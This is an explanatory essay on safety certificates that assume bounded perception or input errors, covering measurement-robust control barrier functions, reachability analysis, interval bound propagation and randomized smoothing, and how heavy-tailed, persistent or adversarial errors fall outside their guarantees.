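# Safety guarantees that assume bounded errors, and what happens when errors are heavy-tailed or adversarial

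## What a safety certificate says and what it assumes

A safety certificate is a proof or computed result showing that a system has a stated safety property as long as stated assumptions hold. Engineers produce certificates for aircraft controllers, robots and cars, and for about a decade researchers have tried to extend them to systems that perceive the world through machine learning. Many of these certificates assume that some error, usually in what the system perceives, stays below a known size.

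Suppose a car uses a camera to judge its distance from the car ahead. A neural network estimates the gap from each image, and a controller brakes or accelerates according to that estimate. The designers want the gap never to fall below 5 metres. If they know that the estimate is never wrong by more than half a metre, they can have the controller keep the estimated gap at 5.5 metres or more. The true gap is then at least 5 metres, because it is at least the estimate minus 0.5. A full proof must also show that the brakes can keep the estimated gap there, which depends on speed, road grip and reaction time. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains the idea with a speedometer. A driver who knows that the dial is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by staying 5 below the limit.

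A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do. The car's specification is that the gap must never fall below 5 metres. The safe set is the set of states that the system must never leave, which here means all states with a gap of at least 5 metres. The perception error is the difference between the true state of the world and the state that the perception system reports. The error bound, written ε, is the largest error size that the certificate allows for, which is half a metre in this example.

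*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) states these ideas in their usual mathematical form. It describes the safe set by a function h of the state x, with h(x) ≥ 0 inside the set; for the car, h would be the gap minus 5. The system is safe if every path that starts inside the set stays inside it. The paper's theorem has the same structure as the one-line proof above. If the estimation error never exceeds ε, a controller that keeps an extra margin, larger for larger ε, keeps the system in the safe set.

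In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) give the example of a specification that requires a car to keep a minimum distance from every other object. They note that this avoids having to define what it means for a neural network to recognise a pedestrian correctly, since the specification concerns only the car's distance from things. The safety argument must still account for the network's reliability, which it includes as an assumption.

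### The proof, the assumption and the car

Someone who calls such a car "proven safe" may mean that the proof is correct, that its assumption is true, or that the car will keep its distance. These claims need different evidence. A mathematician or a proof-checking program can determine whether the conclusion follows from the assumption without examining the car. But we have to measure whether the error from this camera and network stays within half a metre in rain, at dusk and behind a dirty trailer, because work on the controller can't establish that.

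Suppose low sun causes the network to report a gap of 9 metres when the true gap is 5. The controller closes in and the car breaks its specification. The proof is still correct, because it covers only errors of up to half a metre. For larger errors, the certificate does not establish whether the car will meet its specification or break it. If the network had reported 3 metres instead, the error would also have exceeded the bound, but the car would only have braked unnecessarily.

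Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the relation as a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here ⊨ means "satisfies", m is the mathematical model of the system, x is the data and other material from the design stage, and Ĝ is the guarantee proved about m and x. The real system is w, its environment is e, and G is the guarantee that people on the road care about. The assumption A concerns u, which is m, x, w and e together, because A has to connect the model with the world. Without A, the left side contains only a theorem about m and x.

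The literature often leaves parts of A unstated, even though the guarantee depends on them. Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the labels. Assumptions about sensing and perception made up only 8.5% of the assumption labels, compared with 53.8% for assumptions about the model. The sensing figure may be low partly because their search terms favoured modelling and verification papers, and because their broad "abstraction" label could include assumptions about sensors. Even so, they found many analyses that seemed to assume accurate sensing without stating it.

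One reason is that engineers often design the controller as though it knew the true state, or at least as though the estimate would converge to it, and deal with perception afterwards. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) formally assumes that a perfect observer and a matching controller exist which together keep the system safe. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois, whose work on lane-keeping and aircraft landing Quanta Magazine describes, also began from perfect perception, then worked out how much error the system could tolerate. They call this band of permitted error a perception contract. Working out that tolerance matters because, as the roboticist Luca Carlone told the magazine, the controller acts on perception results and "there's no guarantee that those results are correct."

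A safety certificate can also include a probability that its assumption holds. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) studies a shield, a filter that passes only actions that meet a safety test. If the true model of the perception errors lies within a set estimated from data, every action the shield passes is acceptable with at least a chosen probability. The guarantee gives a separate probability that the set contains the true model. Separating the two probabilities shows how much of the remaining risk comes from doubt about the assumption.

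### What "bounded" can mean

The half-metre limit is a hard bound, meaning that |e| ≤ ε for every error e at every moment. It needs no probabilities and covers any pattern of errors within the bound, including the worst one, but a single error larger than ε voids the guarantee. Li and colleagues object that a fixed bound hides the level of risk, since a reader cannot tell whether half a metre is a physical limit of the device or a value that the errors exceed once in a thousand images. Making ε very large is a poor remedy, because with a bound of 10 metres the car in the example would have to keep an estimated gap of 15 metres.

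A weaker assumption limits how probable large errors are: Pr(|e| > ε) ≤ δ, where δ is some small number. The designers might assume that at most one image in 10,000 gives an error above half a metre. For a camera that takes ten images a second, this still allows one such error about every 17 minutes on average. The inequality also does not limit the size of these errors, so an error of 60 centimetres counts the same as one of 40 metres. Designers often get such a limit by assuming a whole distribution for the errors, such as a normal distribution with a certain spread.

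The third version assumes only that the distribution lies near a reference one, usually built from past data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare the three versions in the mathematics of decision-making, where they are much older than learned perception. Planning for a known distribution goes back to 1955, and planning for the worst case within a set goes back to 1973. Kuhn and colleagues argue that assuming a known distribution is unrealistic in many practical settings, and that decisions tuned to one can go wrong when it is slightly off. Worst-case planning treats every value in the set alike and can be too cautious to use. Planning for the worst distribution within some radius of the reference one is a compromise between the two, and the designer can shrink the radius as data accumulate.

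Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, apply the compromise to vehicles. Their controller keeps a backup manoeuvre ready and must decide how long it can wait before switching to it. At each time step, it simulates many runs for each possible switching time, with random errors drawn from the reference distribution. The method assumes that the reference distribution could be turned into the true one by shifting each possible error by no more than a distance β (mathematicians call this an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius β). If a unit shift in the errors changes a run's safety margin by at most L, then a shift of β changes it by at most L·β. So the method counts every simulated run with a margin below L·β as a failure, uses the count to compute an upper limit on the probability of failure, and picks the latest switching time for which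 that limit is low enough. They tested it on models of a simple car, a racing car and an F-16.

That whole derivation depends on β, which the theorem takes as known. When β is unknown, Cherenson and colleagues write, a designer can treat it as a tuning parameter that trades performance against robustness, as is common in the field. This is reasonable engineering, but it weakens the certificate. If the designer chooses β because the vehicle drove well, the theorem is still true, but there is no evidence that its condition holds.

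In practice, researchers mix the versions. Mitra's group proves that a system is safe if its errors stay within a hard band. It then offers, as Mitra told Quanta Magazine, a statistical guarantee of whether and to what degree a given network stays within that band. The conclusion about the real vehicle can be no stronger than this statistical guarantee.

### Light and heavy tails

How much the choice matters depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning its rare large values. In a light-tailed distribution, large values become rare at least exponentially fast, where exponentially means that the probability halves with every further step of some fixed length. Sub-Gaussian distributions are a narrower class of light-tailed distributions, whose large values become rare at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. The exponential distribution is light-tailed but not sub-Gaussian.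 Human height is close to sub-Gaussian, since most men are within about 25 centimetres of the average and nobody is 4 metres tall. In a heavy-tailed distribution, large values become rare more slowly than any exponential rate, for example as a power of their size.

A passage on *power laws*, a web page of collected quotations, imagines an America where heights follow a power law but still average about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people there are 17 centimetres tall, about 10,000 are as tall as a giraffe, and one is as tall as the Empire State Building, at 381 metres. A surveyor who measured a thousand of these people would most likely find nobody as tall as a giraffe, and might report in good faith that nobody exceeds some modest height. A camera with errors of this kind would be accurate to a few centimetres in image after image and then, once, miss the car ahead entirely.

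A hard bound assumes that such an error never happens, while a limit on the probability of exceeding half a metre allows it if it is rare. In the neighbourhood that Cherenson and colleagues use, no error moves by more than β, so the true distribution has the same kind of tail as the reference distribution, shifted outwards by at most β. If the reference is light-tailed and β is finite, the neighbourhood therefore contains no heavy-tailed distributions. A neighbourhood of all distributions with a given mean and variance does include many heavy-tailed ones, though Kuhn and colleagues note that such sets also contain implausible distributions that ample data would rule out.

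### Guarantees for AI systems in general

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes certificates of this conditional form for AI as a whole. It argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system and that developers should supply quantitative guarantees. The proposal combines a specification, a world model and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the verifier produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, which should cover all the relevant future effects and, "if feasible", over-approximate them, meaning that it allows everything the real world can do and possibly more. The half-metre band does this for a camera. Most of the error sequences it allows will never occur, but a car that is safe against all of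 them is safe against the real ones.

The qualifier "if feasible" matters. Seshia and colleagues warned in 2017 that for a car in rush-hour traffic, an over-approximate model would probably raise too many false alarms to be useful. If the model allows for any nearby driver swerving at any moment, the only safe plan is to stay parked. A tighter model avoids this problem but may leave out something that happens. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model's assumptions may hold only part of the time, and they show in a footnote how to account for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in the world over n steps with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001 and n is 1,000, that is about 37%. The calculation requires the limit p to hold at each step whatever happened before, and p is itself an assumed bound on an error.

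They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough by saying that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down. That seems right, though limited. They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that accurate models are possible. This is less convincing, because a system can predict well enough to act even if no one can state how wrong its predictions may be, and a certificate needs such a statement.

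*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes formal verification as giving "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". It adds that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models. One obstacle is writing the specification. The car's specification fits into a single inequality, but whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends, as Dalrymple and colleagues observe, on many facts about the world and on the word "harmful", whose boundaries are disputed. A proof helps only with verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification. Song and colleagues distinguish this from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system serve the people concerned.

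The effort of writing proofs was another obstacle in 2024, when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees imposed a very high burden even for simple properties of software. AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of hard theorems. These include OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which the company formulated in full in the proof checker Lean, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Evidence for a certificate's assumptions is therefore now scarcer than proof.

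## How an error bound becomes a safety margin in control

For the car with a camera, turning the error bound into a margin took one subtraction. For a machine that balances, steers or carries momentum, engineers must derive the margin from its equations of motion. They often use a control barrier function, which is the function h that marks out the safe set, and restrict the controller's actions so that h never falls below zero.

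### The barrier condition

The method assumes that the state changes according to

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and u is the control input, such as a speed or a motor torque. The function f describes how the state moves when the input is zero, and g describes what the input adds. It follows that h changes at the rate a(x) + b(x)u, where a(x) is the rate with no input and b(x) is the effect of each unit of input. (The literature writes these as L_f h and L_g h.) The barrier condition is

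a(x) + b(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often just a constant gain times h. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and the condition lets it fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there.

In practice, a safety filter enforces the condition. An ordinary controller proposes an input, and the filter replaces it with the nearest input that meets the condition. The controller itself need not be safe, since the proof relies on the filter.

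### Replacing the true state with an estimate

The filter needs the true state x but has only an estimate x̂. Evaluating the condition at x̂ breaks the proof, because the system may not be in that state. Dean and colleagues repair the proof by bounding the error in the condition when the estimate is off by at most ε.

Move everything to one side and write c(x, u) = a(x) + b(x)u + α(h(x)). Safety requires c(x, u) ≥ 0 at the true state, while the filter can compute only c(x̂, u). If the two values never differ by more than M, it is enough to demand c(x̂, u) ≥ M. Lipschitz constants supply M. The Lipschitz constant of a quantity is the steepest rate at which it can change as the state changes, so an error of size ε in the state shifts the quantity by at most ε times the constant. Let K_a, K_b and K_α be the constants for a(x), b(x) and α(h(x)). Adding up the three possible shifts gives the measurement-robust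 barrier condition:

a(x̂) + b(x̂)u − ε(K_a + K_α + K_b‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

where ‖u‖ is the size of the input. The term εK_a covers mistakes about how the system moves by itself. If a Segway leans further than its estimate shows, for example, gravity is tipping it faster than the filter calculates. The term εK_α covers mistakes about how close the system is to the boundary.

The last term, εK_b‖u‖, covers error in the predicted effect of the input, and it grows with the input because the input multiplies that error. If the estimate places a robot to the left of a post when it is on the right, steering left takes it into the post, and steering harder gets it there sooner. A stronger evasive action can therefore be less safe than a gentle one. When ε is zero, all three terms vanish and the condition reduces to the ordinary one.

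For a large enough ε, no input may satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues show that one exists at a given estimate if

ε < max{ ‖b(x̂)‖ / K_b , (a(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (K_a + K_α) }

Each unit of input, pointed in the best direction, adds ‖b(x̂)‖ to the left side of the robust condition and subtracts εK_b. If ‖b(x̂)‖ is larger than εK_b, a big enough input always satisfies the condition, which is the first entry in the brackets. Otherwise the best choice is no input, and the second entry determines when that is enough. Designers checking this before the machine runs know only the possible true states, not the estimates it will produce. The error they can tolerate is half as large, because b and the other quantities may be less favourable at the estimate than at the true state.

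The proof lets the input grow without limit, but real motors have limits. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, tested the measurement-robust filter on a one-dimensional system with limited input. When they doubled the measurement error from 0.1 to 0.2, the filter's optimisation failed because no permitted input met the condition. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses input limits and estimation error together. It shrinks the set in which the estimate must stay, then proves that at least one safe controller exists for every estimate in that smaller set.

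Even when a safe input exists, the margin can keep the machine from doing its task. *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control* (van Dolderen, 2025) describes a single worst-case ε as inflating every obstacle. Two inflated obstacles can close a gap that the robot would fit through, so the robot stops in front of it. Margins that adapt to the current uncertainty can reopen some of these gaps.

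### A car approaching an obstacle

For example, a car drives straight at an obstacle and must stay at least 2 m away. For simplicity, the controller sets the speed u directly, so the gap d shrinks by u metres per second. Then h = d − 2, a = 0 and b = −1. With a gain of 1 per second, α(h) = h, and the ordinary barrier condition becomes u ≤ d − 2.

Now let the car have only an estimated gap, with ε = 0.5 m. Since a and b are constants, K_a and K_b are zero. K_α is 1 per second, because each metre of gap changes the permitted speed by 1 m/s. The margin is therefore 0.5 m/s, and the rule becomes

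u ≤ estimated gap − 2.5

At an estimated 10 m, the car may drive at up to 7.5 m/s. If the estimate is too high by the full half metre, the true gap is 9.5 m, where the ordinary condition sets the same limit. A car that always drives as fast as the rule allows slows down and settles 2.5 m from the obstacle if its estimates are perfect, or 2 m away if they are always 0.5 m too high.

Suppose instead that the estimate is always 3 m too high. The permitted speed is then the true gap plus 0.5, which reaches zero only when the true gap is −0.5 m, past the obstacle's surface. If the estimated gap starts at 10 m, the true gap is 7 m. The car crosses the 2 m line after about 1.1 seconds and hits the obstacle after about 2.7 seconds, still moving at 0.5 m/s. If the obstacle did not stop it, the car would settle 2.5 m past the 2 m line, which is the 3 m error minus the 0.5 m bound. In this example,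 any constant over-estimate larger than ε breaches the limit by the error minus ε.

Control theorists have a general form of this result. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, proved that a disturbed system still stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops this as input-to-state safety, in which the system stays within a slightly larger set and the enlargement depends on the size of the disturbance. In the car example, the bad estimate acts as a 2.5 m/s disturbance added to the speed, and the enlarged set is all gaps above −0.5 m. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies this to humanoid robots, again for bounded disturbances.

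This is reassuring when the excess is small, since the system does not fail as soon as an error exceeds ε, but it does not help much when the enlarged set contains the obstacle.

### Brief and lasting errors

The car needed more than a second to break its limit, so how long an error lasts matters as well as its size. Suppose the car is waiting at its resting gap of 2.5 m, with a camera that takes ten images a second, and holds its speed between images. One image over-estimates the gap by 3 m. The filter receives a reading of 5.5 m and permits 3 m/s, and in a tenth of a second the car moves 0.3 m, to a true gap of 2.2 m. If the next image is accurate, the rule gives a maximum speed of −0.3 m/s, so the car must back away. It never comes within 2 m of the obstacle, although the error was six times the bound.

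With two such images in a row, the gap falls to 1.93 m and the car breaks its specification. After about 17 in a row, or 1.7 seconds, it reaches the obstacle. Knowing that one image in 10,000 exceeds the bound is not enough to tell whether the bad images come singly or in runs. Low sun or a dirty lens will usually spoil many in a row.

A brief error is harmless only if it is also moderate. In the same set-up, a single over-estimate of more than 5 m breaks the 2 m limit, and one of 25 m causes a collision if the car can reach 25 m/s at once. A real car's inertia prevents that and filters out some brief errors, but it also means the car needs room to brake. Raising the gain from 1 to 5 per second would make the single 3 m error more dangerous, permitting 15 m/s and bringing the car to within 1 m of the obstacle. The barrier theorem doesn't account for these effects because it assumes a hard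 bound.

### The simulated Segway

Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over unless its motors keep it upright. The safe set limited its pitch angle and how fast that angle could change. In the first test, they subtracted a constant offset of 0.2, equal to the error bound, from the true pitch angle. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set, while the measurement-robust filter kept it inside. This agrees with the theorem, though a constant offset is only one of the error patterns the theorem covers.

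The second test used learned perception. A fixed virtual camera recorded the Segway at 15 frames a second, and a kernel regression estimated position and pitch from each image's similarity to 800 training images. The training images came from a regular grid of positions and angles, with noise added to the labels. Dean and colleagues again set ε = 0.2 and ran both filters from the same starting state. The Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter and stayed inside it with the robust filter.

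The largest estimate error was 0.183 in the unsafe run and 0.201 in the safe one. The unsafe run supports the case for a margin, since errors within the bound were enough to defeat a filter that ignored them. In the safe run, the largest error was slightly above the bound, ε = 0.2. The theorem measures errors by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all the state's coordinates, but the caption that reports 0.201 gives no norm or units. If 0.201 is also a Euclidean norm, the error exceeded the bound by 0.001, and the proof does not cover the run even though the Segway stayed safe. If it is a different norm, the two numbers cannot be compared directly. Dean and colleagues infer safety from the fact that the learned errors stayed below the largest error for which a safe input exists, but that limit guarantees only that the filter has an input to choose, and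 the filter's margin still protects only against errors up to 0.2.

An excess of 0.001 probably did no harm, as in the car, and Lipschitz constants usually leave some margin. But the result is one successful run in which the assumption may have failed, so it is weak evidence that the assumption holds.

The certificate also relies on unproven Lipschitz constants. Dean and colleagues estimated them by evaluating the relevant functions on a grid around the Segway's balance point and taking the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points. A function can be steeper between the points or outside the grid, so this method can make the constants, and therefore the margin, too small.

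The paper also describes a relaxed filter for cases where no input satisfies the condition. It adds a slack variable δ, the amount by which the input may miss the condition, and penalises large values of δ. The relaxed filter can always return an input, but as Dean and colleagues acknowledge, it no longer necessarily enforces safety. Logging δ would show when the machine was running outside its certificate.

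The theorem also assumes that each state produces exactly one camera image and that each image determines the state. This is reasonable in a simulation with fixed lighting, but outdoors the same position gives different images at noon and at dusk, and two positions on a plain road can look alike. Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, drop the requirement that images determine the state. Their estimator returns a set that should contain the true state with high probability, and they train a controller and a barrier function together to handle every state in the set. When perception confuses very different states, the method can fail to find a controller, and it then lists the estimates that caused the failure. The real system's safety is guaranteed only as long as the set contains the true state.

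A year after the simulation, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tested the method on a physical Segway with a tracking camera. The Segway drove forward at 1 m/s and had to stop before a line 2 m from the origin of its starting area. They chose ε = 0.4 m after comparing the camera's estimates with a motion-capture system. With the ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position stayed safe. With the robust filter, both the true and estimated positions stayed safe. To ensure that a safe input existed, they added a backup controller that could bring the Segway to a balanced stop within a second. They still estimated some of the Lipschitz constants by sampling, and they left the question of whether a safe input exists for general systems to future work.

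### Learned barriers

Later methods make the margin less restrictive, but each still relies on some assumption about the error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) designs a robust barrier without knowing how large the error is, but the resulting guarantee still depends on the error's size. Rober, Rose and How point out that above a certain error, the method guarantees only that the system stays within an inflated version of the safe set.

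*A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) avoids the Lipschitz constants with a filter that looks for one input satisfying the barrier condition at every state the system might be in. The filter was less conservative than earlier methods in the paper's simulations, but it can make a robot hesitate. For example, if the robot might be slightly left or slightly right of an obstacle's centre, no single turn suits both cases.

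*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) proposes a compromise. Its filter takes the worst case over all possible states for the part of the condition that does not involve the input, and uses the estimate for the part that does. The condition can then fail only if the input has a worse effect at the true state than at the estimate. After choosing an input, the filter can calculate the largest such difference and certify the input if the condition holds by at least that much. A second version replaces the worst-case calculation with a neural network, which learns the margin from the first version and then from simulated runs. This version is faster and less cautious, but it has no formal guarantee.

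In 1,000 simulated flights at an error level of 0.3, a quadrotor hit the obstacle or broke another limit in 17.7% of runs with an ordinary barrier filter and in none with either new version. A four-legged robot then crossed a space with two obstacles safely in all ten runs with the learned filter and in seven of ten with the ordinary one. Ten runs per filter are too few to establish the difference firmly.

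In all these tests, the errors stayed within the assumed bound. In simulation, Rober and colleagues drew a constant error from inside the known bound for each run. On the robot, whose odometry underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%, they added a sideways error of 15 cm and set the bound to cover both errors. The tests therefore show how well the filters use a correct bound but provide no evidence about how they perform with a wrong one. The filter also takes the equations of motion as known.

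### Reachability under worst-case perception error

Reachability analysis computes all the states from which the system could end up in an unsafe one, rather than imposing a condition at each moment. The Hamilton–Jacobi version treats this as a game in which an opponent picks the worst disturbance at every instant. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) lets the opponent pick the perception errors too. The method combines a finished controller with the perception system and the equations of motion, then checks whether any sequence of errors within the bound leads to failure.

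Lin and colleagues' main example is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with a neural network that estimates its sideways position and heading from a wing-mounted camera. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. They measured the network's errors on test images and tried bounds that covered different fractions of them. The aircraft was provably safe with bounds that covered up to 99.68% of the test errors. At 99.7%, the original controller was unsafe, though other settings of its two gains remained safe.

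The analysis is conservative about errors inside the bound, since it allows for the worst possible sequence of them over the whole 20 seconds. It does not cover the 0.32% of errors that fall outside the bound. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, about half of all 20-second runs would include at least one such error. Many of those runs would probably still end safely, for the same reason that the car survived one bad image, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

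Random testing cannot replace the worst-case calculation. In a second example, a lunar rover navigates in the dark with a position error that grows by 0.1 m every second. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state on a grid. The simulations found no crash from many starting states where the reachability method had found a sequence of errors that causes one. More runs were unlikely to help, because the results had settled within the first tenth of the runs.

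Lin and colleagues model perception as the true state plus a bounded error. They say this loses no generality, because the bound can always be made large enough to contain every error that occurs in use, though a larger bound makes control more cautious. This is mathematically correct, but nobody choosing the bound knows how large the largest future error will be.

The GUARDIAN filter of Rober and colleagues uses reachability while the machine is running. At each step it takes the current image and a limit on how much an attacker could have altered it, and computes the range of estimates the network could have produced from the unaltered image. It widens that range by the network's ordinary error bound and picks a control input that is safe for the states inside. In a simulated taxiing test, altered images caused the aircraft to leave the runway without the filter but not with it. For a short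 stretch, some of the states in the filter's range were already off the runway, and it commanded a full right turn, which moved all the states in a safe direction.

The proof assumes that both error limits hold and that such a shared safe direction exists. A runway edge provides one, but an obstacle straight ahead does not, because the robot can pass on either side. When Rober, Jia and How later tried GUARDIAN on obstacle avoidance, it often failed to choose a side, and some runs ended in collisions even though the estimation errors were within the bound.

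## Certificates against bounded input changes, and attackers who ignore the bound

The GUARDIAN filter has to work out how far an attacker's changes to an image could have moved a network's estimate. Researchers developed the methods for this mainly on image classifiers, networks that give each picture a label such as "stop sign". A robustness certificate for such a network is a proof that no input within a perturbation ball changes its output. The perturbation ball contains every input within a fixed distance of a given one. For a network f, an image x and a radius r, the proof establishes that

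f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

The changes this allows an attacker to make depend on the norm ‖·‖, which measures distance. A colour image is a list of brightness values, three per pixel, scaled here from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean norm from the previous section, and an ℓ2 ball lets a few values change a lot if the rest hardly move.

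In their tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate proves only that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. For a network that outputs a number, such as the gap to the car ahead, the certificate limits how far a bounded input change can shift that number. The network's ordinary error is added to that shift, as in GUARDIAN.

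### Propagating intervals through the layers

One way to get a certificate is to run the network on ranges instead of single numbers. Each layer typically computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple function to each sum, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If every input lies in a range with centre μ and half-width ρ, then the sums Wx + b lie in ranges with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|ρ, where |W| is the table of weights with the minus signs removed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this step, called interval bound propagation, as the core of all the recent leading methods for training certifiable networks. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) sets out the final step, which computes a lower bound on the winning label's score minus each other label's score. If all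 these bounds are positive, no image in the ball changes the label.

Suppose an "image" has two values, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and each may change by up to 0.05 in either direction. The first layer computes u = x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂, so u is between 0.9 and 1.1 and v is between 0.1 and 0.3. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. Label A's score exceeds label B's by u + v − 0.9, which is between 0.1 and 0.5. Because this lead is always positive, the network has a certificate for label A.

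If each input value can change by up to 0.1, the ranges become 0.8 to 1.2 for u and 0 to 0.4 for v, so the computed lead runs from −0.1 to 0.7 and the method can't issue a certificate. Label A is still safe, because u + v equals 2x₁ and the true lead therefore never falls below 0.1. The computed range is too wide because the method assumes u and v can take their worst values at the same time, which would need two different values of x₁. In a deep network, this imprecision accumulates from layer to layer. It is worst at neurons whose range straddles zero, where the ReLU may or may not be active.

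Stronger verifiers track how each neuron depends on the inputs. Where that isn't enough, they take a neuron that could be either active or inactive and bound the two cases separately. A verifier that keeps splitting until it finds either a proof or a counterexample is called complete. The number of cases can double with each neuron split, and complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them.

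### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid looking inside the network at all. They start from any classifier f and build a new one, g, which adds random noise to the image many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label. The noise on each value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If f gives the winning label to noisy copies with probability p, greater than one half, then g returns the same label for every image closer than

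R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

in the ℓ2 norm. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The proof bounds how far p can drop when an attacker moves the image by δ. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some of them may cross into a region where f gives another label. Among all classifiers with the same p at the original image, p drops most for one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that classifier, the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stays above one half, and the winning label keeps its majority, as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R = σΦ⁻¹(p). The argument doesn't depend on how f works, so it applies to networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone can't support a larger radius, since the flat-boundary classifier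 changes its label just beyond R.

The theorem assumes the bound on ‖δ‖, but it does not assume that errors in the world are light-tailed. The normal distribution describes noise that the defender generates, so it is known exactly.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of size 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is less than one of the 255 steps in a value's range. An attacker can instead concentrate the change on fewer values. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps to one value, 25 steps to each of 100 values, or 8 steps to each of 1,000.

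The probability p has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures with 1,000 labels. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Sampling also caps the radius, at about 1.9 for σ = 0.5, because even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is still slightly below 1. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an analytic approximation. It reports computing certificates almost ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

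### How much researchers can certify

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. For ℓ2 changes, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names two leading approaches, smoothing and Lipschitz networks. Lipschitz networks use the Lipschitz constant from the previous section. If a network's scores can change by at most L per unit of change in the image, another label can outscore the top label only after the image changes by at least the top label's lead divided by (√2·L). Designers build the network so that L is 1 and train it to produce large leads. Computing a certificate then takes one run of the network and involves no randomness.

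*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) scaled Lipschitz networks to two billion parameters and beat earlier ones at almost every radius tested. For ℓ∞ changes, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on a yearly contest for verification programs, gives certified accuracies for recent interval-trained networks. The winning verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table compares these results with 2019 results for smoothing. CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny pictures, each with one of ten labels.

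| Images | Allowed change | Method | Accuracy, unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Interval training, complete verifier | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Interval training, complete verifier | 57.2% | 35.5% |
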